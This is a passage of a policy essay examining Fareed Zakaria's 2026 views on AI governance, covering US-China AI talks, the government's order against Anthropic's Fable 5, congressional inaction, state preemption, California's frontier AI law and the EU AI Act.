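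Zakaria himself made the nuclear comparison on 17 May 2026, in his opening commentary on CNN after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. He had been harsh about Trump's foreign policy but thought Trump might have the right instincts on China. He said the United States and China would be rivals for decades, but fierce competition need not stop them from trading, talking, or working together "where possible" on AI safety, nuclear stability, financial crises and pandemics. He recalled that Washington and Moscow had continued arms control talks even at moments of intense hostility because both understood that unmanaged rivalry could end in catastrophe, which he said "remains true today."

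Zakaria thinks rivalry leaves room for agreement and, if anything, makes talks more necessary. He cited a warning Kissinger gave him shortly before dying about how nationalist competition led to war in 1914. But he recommended only talks, and did not propose limits on AI, inspectors or a treaty. His position is therefore much less ambitious than the one Dodge and Hochberg attack. It is also much easier to defend, because two governments can discuss accidents or terrorism without counting anything. AI safety was one item in a list of four, and the phrase "where possible" leaves open how much he expects.

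His other argument that day complicates the analogy. He said China differs from the Soviet Union because it has the world's second largest economy, is the leading trading partner of more than 120 countries, and rivals America in technology. He meant that a full cold war would tear the global economy apart, which is a reason to cooperate. But unlike the missile limits that Washington and Moscow agreed to, limits on AI would apply to products that both economies increasingly depend on, so the interdependence he values could make them harder to accept.

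Neither of his guests that day discussed AI safety, and he didn't ask them about it. Matthew Pottinger, who had handled China policy in Trump's first term, called the summit a return to the détente of the 1970s, which the Soviet Union had exploited to expand its influence, and warned against giving China "a leg up on A.I." Jessica Chen Weiss of Johns Hopkins thought Trump's volatility was the greater threat to stable relations. Zakaria put Pottinger's case to her forcefully, listing China's military construction in the South China Sea and its theft of intellectual property, so his hopes for cooperation don't seem to rest on an optimistic view of Beijing.

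Zakaria's commentary criticised Biden's team for publicly scolding China and did not mention the best precedent for agreement between the two countries. In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he has reason to think well of it, and neither side can verify what the other has built into its command system. But it shows that the two countries could agree on a point where neither had anything to gain from refusing.

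By the autumn the prospects for going further were mixed. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to talk about, which is close to Zakaria's view. Bremmer (2026) thought in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* that the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation. Zakaria's Cold War example is some comfort, though the history was rougher than he made it sound. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in late 1983, and talks did not resume until 1985. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases.

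## What Washington has not done and what Europe has

*AI is too important to govern by grudge*, Zakaria's column of 19 June 2026, is about who governs AI in the United States. It appeared a month after he recommended talks with Beijing, and the week after the Trump administration in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the commercial relative of its Mythos model. According to reports he cited, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. He called the forced withdrawal the first visible battle over who governs AI and whether they do it "through rules and institutions or through improvisation and raw power."

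The title makes it fairly clear which he prefers. He had made much the same distinction in February about the administration's handling of business, and now he himself applied it to AI. On television he has said almost nothing about Congress's part in this, so one has to infer his view of its record from his remarks on other subjects.

### The order against Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and the directive came on 12 June. An urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had set off a scramble inside the White House, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic complained that officials gave no details of the threat. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safeguards, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*. An opinion column, Oman Observer's *Battle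 with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, said the government had used export controls and presumed that officials feared Chinese access to a jailbroken version.

If that was the fear, acting quickly was defensible, and food regulators also order recalls at short notice. But a food company can read the safety standard beforehand, and a 2010 law entitles it to a hearing within two days of a recall order. Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Trump later said that a competitor had "turned Anthropic in" and that he no longer saw the company as a threat. He may have been right both before and after he changed his mind, but nobody outside the White House can tell without a written test, which is a good argument for Zakaria's position.

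A new agency wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. On 26 April, CNN showed part of Zakaria's documentary *The Imperial Presidency*, in which he traced the "unitary executive" theory to Ronald Reagan's Justice Department. Under this theory, the president has complete control over executive branch agencies, including those that Congress created and shaped. Zakaria called it novel and ultimately dangerous. He wasn't discussing AI, but a president with that much control could use an agency that licenses AI models against a company he disliked. Congress would have to guard against this in the statute itself by requiring published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal.

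### Did Congress wait too long?

The usual case for passing such a statute soon has three premises:

1. AI develops faster than lawmakers work.
2. Social media showed what it costs to wait.
3. Companies will not restrain themselves voluntarily.

Zakaria has plainly asserted only the last of these, in his February interview with Meredith Whittaker. His 2023 call to regulate TikTok is relevant to the second, but he was talking about social media, not drawing a lesson for AI. He has mentioned the first mainly as an objection. In April he told Sebastian Mallaby that people often say governments will be too slow and don't understand the technology, and asked him how he would reply.

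Senators made the social media argument themselves at the hearing of 16 May 2023 where Sam Altman testified. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reports that Cory Booker admonished his colleagues too. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), in *To move forward with AI*, described a sense of urgency shared by both parties. They work for groups that campaign for social media reform, so they had reason to welcome it.

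Two days after the hearing, the technology reporter Timothy B. Lee published a sceptical reply, which *Congressional Digest* later reprinted. In *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI*, Lee (2024) accepted that a fairly broad consensus now held that social media had deepened partisan divisions and worsened mental health, but he was not sure that Congress had moved too slowly. A 2006 bill gives his doubt some support. The House voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries block social networks, mainly because of sexual predators on MySpace. The bill, which died in the Senate, would have done nothing about the recommendation algorithms that people now blame for polarisation, because hardly anyone was worried about them yet.

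Congress did legislate early. Section 230, passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *Congress should pass AI law to reassure the public* describes how American courts have begun to get around it by treating addictive design as a product defect, while other countries ban social media for children. The article treats this as a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat with AI, but one could equally call it an early rule that fixed a mistake in place for thirty years. Social media is therefore poor evidence that any law is better than none. It supports the narrower claim that Congress should avoid granting immunity early and should revisit the laws it has passed. *Will AI regulation avoid past mistakes* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, attributes the comparison between social media and AI partly to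 a general backlash against "Big Tech".

Congress has moved slowly on AI. The Senate held nine forums on it in the autumn of 2023, and the organisers published a "roadmap" the following May instead of a bill. Since then Congress has passed narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, but no comprehensive AI law. This slowness can also be a reason to leave the matter to others. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argued that Congress is often ill-suited to regulating the tech industry and that other ways of reducing the risks are often better. The courts are one of them, but they mostly act after someone has been hurt. Congress could also require developers to test their models and report accidents, and let specialists update the tests, as it does with aircraft. That seems the best way to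 deal with Congress's slowness, provided the specialists are reasonably safe from political orders.

House Speaker Mike Johnson is Zakaria's main opponent on voluntary restraint. In September 2026, after industry leaders had asked for a slowdown, Johnson told them to arrange it themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, as quoted in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Zakaria's remark to Whittaker is a direct objection to this, since a company that slows down alone loses ground. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is some evidence for Johnson's position, because it shows that a company can hold back a product, at least while it is ahead. But that decision did nothing to stop a rival from building and releasing something similar.

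### The China objection

Johnson also argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its advantage over China. Politicians in both parties make similar arguments, according to Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (2026), and critics reply that powerful models with weak safeguards also endanger national security. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI featured in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), believes that stronger regulation is urgent and that the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

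The objection is serious against a moratorium but much weaker against a duty to test a model for a few weeks and report the results, because American models are some months ahead. Mallaby argued on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in July that Washington wants to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) see less conflict in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. They think many Americans don't trust AI and that only swift legislation can restore the trust the technology needs to succeed. If Mallaby is right that the race may depend on which country puts AI to use, public trust is part of the competition with China, and sensible rules could help America win it. But the idea that a law would create trust is still a guess, since Americans don't much trust Congress either.

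### Preemption and California's law

States have filled part of the gap. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of that size. The law requires disclosure but not permission, so California could not have used it to block either Mythos or Fable.

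The industry's allies in Washington want preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Brennen and Sanderson (2025), in *A dangerous plan to 'win' the AI race is circulating*, warned that the ban would stop states from closing the regulatory gap. The Senate removed it, 99 to 1. President Trump then tried to impose preemption by executive order that December, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. By March 2026 Trump was embracing some regulation himself, with gestures towards child safety and electricity bills.

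There is a decent argument for preemption, since fifty different laws would be a nuisance even for a careful company, and a model released in California is available in Ohio the same day. But the argument assumes that a federal law would replace the state ones. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Sam Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the administration had proposed to penalise states without offering any federal substitute. He added that officials had then suggested a federal scheme to keep unsafe models off the market, but quickly backtracked. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers while the National Security Agency was installing it on classified networks. Liccardo's article appeared three weeks before the order against Fable.

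Zakaria does not seem to have taken a side on preemption. His preference for rules and institutions would fit a single national law, but it is hard to reconcile with an order that discourages the states from making rules while Congress has made none.

### After the midterms

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the executives' warnings in September 2026 met "political intransigence in Washington". Most members of Congress were about to leave Washington until after the election. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", but his party was in the minority.

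Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. In June, Axios thought Congress was unlikely to act without broader agreement among lawmakers and within the administration, and the election resolved only some of the disagreement. Perhaps the most likely result is a bargain in which Democrats get testing requirements and Republicans get preemption of state laws. The strictness of the tests would then matter a great deal, because they would replace California's rules as well as add to federal ones.

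### What the EU AI Act requires

Eric Schmidt told Zakaria on GPS in 2023 that the European Union was already regulating AI. The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. An opinion writer in TIME described the Act's main aim as reducing social harms, such as discrimination in hiring.

| Category | Examples | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, manipulation that causes serious harm | Ban |
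| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, medical devices | Risk management, good data, human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure or labelling |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, most video games | No new duties |

General-purpose models have their own rules, because a model that can write poems or computer code has no single use. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

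The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due that month, but technical standards were not ready and companies objected to the cost. So in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

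This history partly supports both sides. The Commission drafted the law in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, so it missed what turned out to be the most important development. But legislators added the chapter during the negotiations, and it took effect before the older rules on hiring and credit.

Zakaria came closest to judging all this in the April interview with Mallaby, when he said "Look at the Europeans" and that they had blocked their progress on AI by regulating. But he was listing other people's arguments against government involvement, and ended by asking Mallaby to respond, so it would be wrong to report the criticism as his. He does not seem to have praised the EU for acting first, either. In October 2025 he complained about Europe's broad speech laws, which suggests that he would not admire a European rule just because it was strict.

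Mallaby didn't answer the point about Europe. The AI Act can't be the main reason that Europe trails, because its most expensive duties had not begun when Zakaria spoke. Google bought DeepMind, a London company and Europe's best-known AI laboratory, ten years before the law existed. Scarcer investment and costly electricity probably explain more. Still, companies consider the rules they expect when deciding where to build, and the TIME writer noted that some member states had complained about harm to innovation.

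### Who decides about Mythos

Zakaria began the April interview by saying that Mythos raised "the whole problem of A.I. governance". He said a handful of companies had an almost superhuman machine and decided who could use it. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Mallaby thought it was crazy that a five-year-old start-up could admit 40 users to its "protective castle" and leave everyone else exposed. He said governments had to get involved.

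His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. After 2022, he said, the United States, Britain, Japan and others set up AI safety institutes that might have grown into something similar, but progress stopped in 2025. This slightly overstates how close the institutes were to the FDA, since they tested models by agreement with the companies and could not block any of them. Britain's institute has also carried on since then. Zakaria suggested that the Trump administration's idea was "basically, no regulations whatsoever", and Mallaby agreed. The order against Fable seven weeks later showed that an administration without rules can still intervene forcefully.

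In April, federal law required almost nothing of Anthropic for Mythos. Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results for the largest models with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's law probably did apply, since giving outside companies a model to use counts as deploying it. If so, Anthropic had to publish its assessment of the risks. The European rules apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market. If Anthropic had offered Mythos there, it would have had to test the model, put safeguards in place and report incidents to the Commission, though the Commission could not have fined it before August.

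None of these laws addresses the inequality Zakaria singled out, which is that Britain had access to Mythos and Germany did not. A bank in Frankfurt has to look for its security flaws without the model, while an American competitor may be able to use it. The laws were written to stop companies from releasing dangerous products carelessly. The EU can fine a company for selling an unsafe model in Germany, but the AI Act does not let it order a company to sell a model there.

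In his opening commentary that same day, Zakaria had said that European governments were looking for alternatives to American software because they feared Washington might one day order companies to cut off critical services. He was talking about Trump's treatment of allies and did not connect this fear with Mythos. In June, after the directive from Washington, Anthropic suspended Fable for all its users, including those in Europe.
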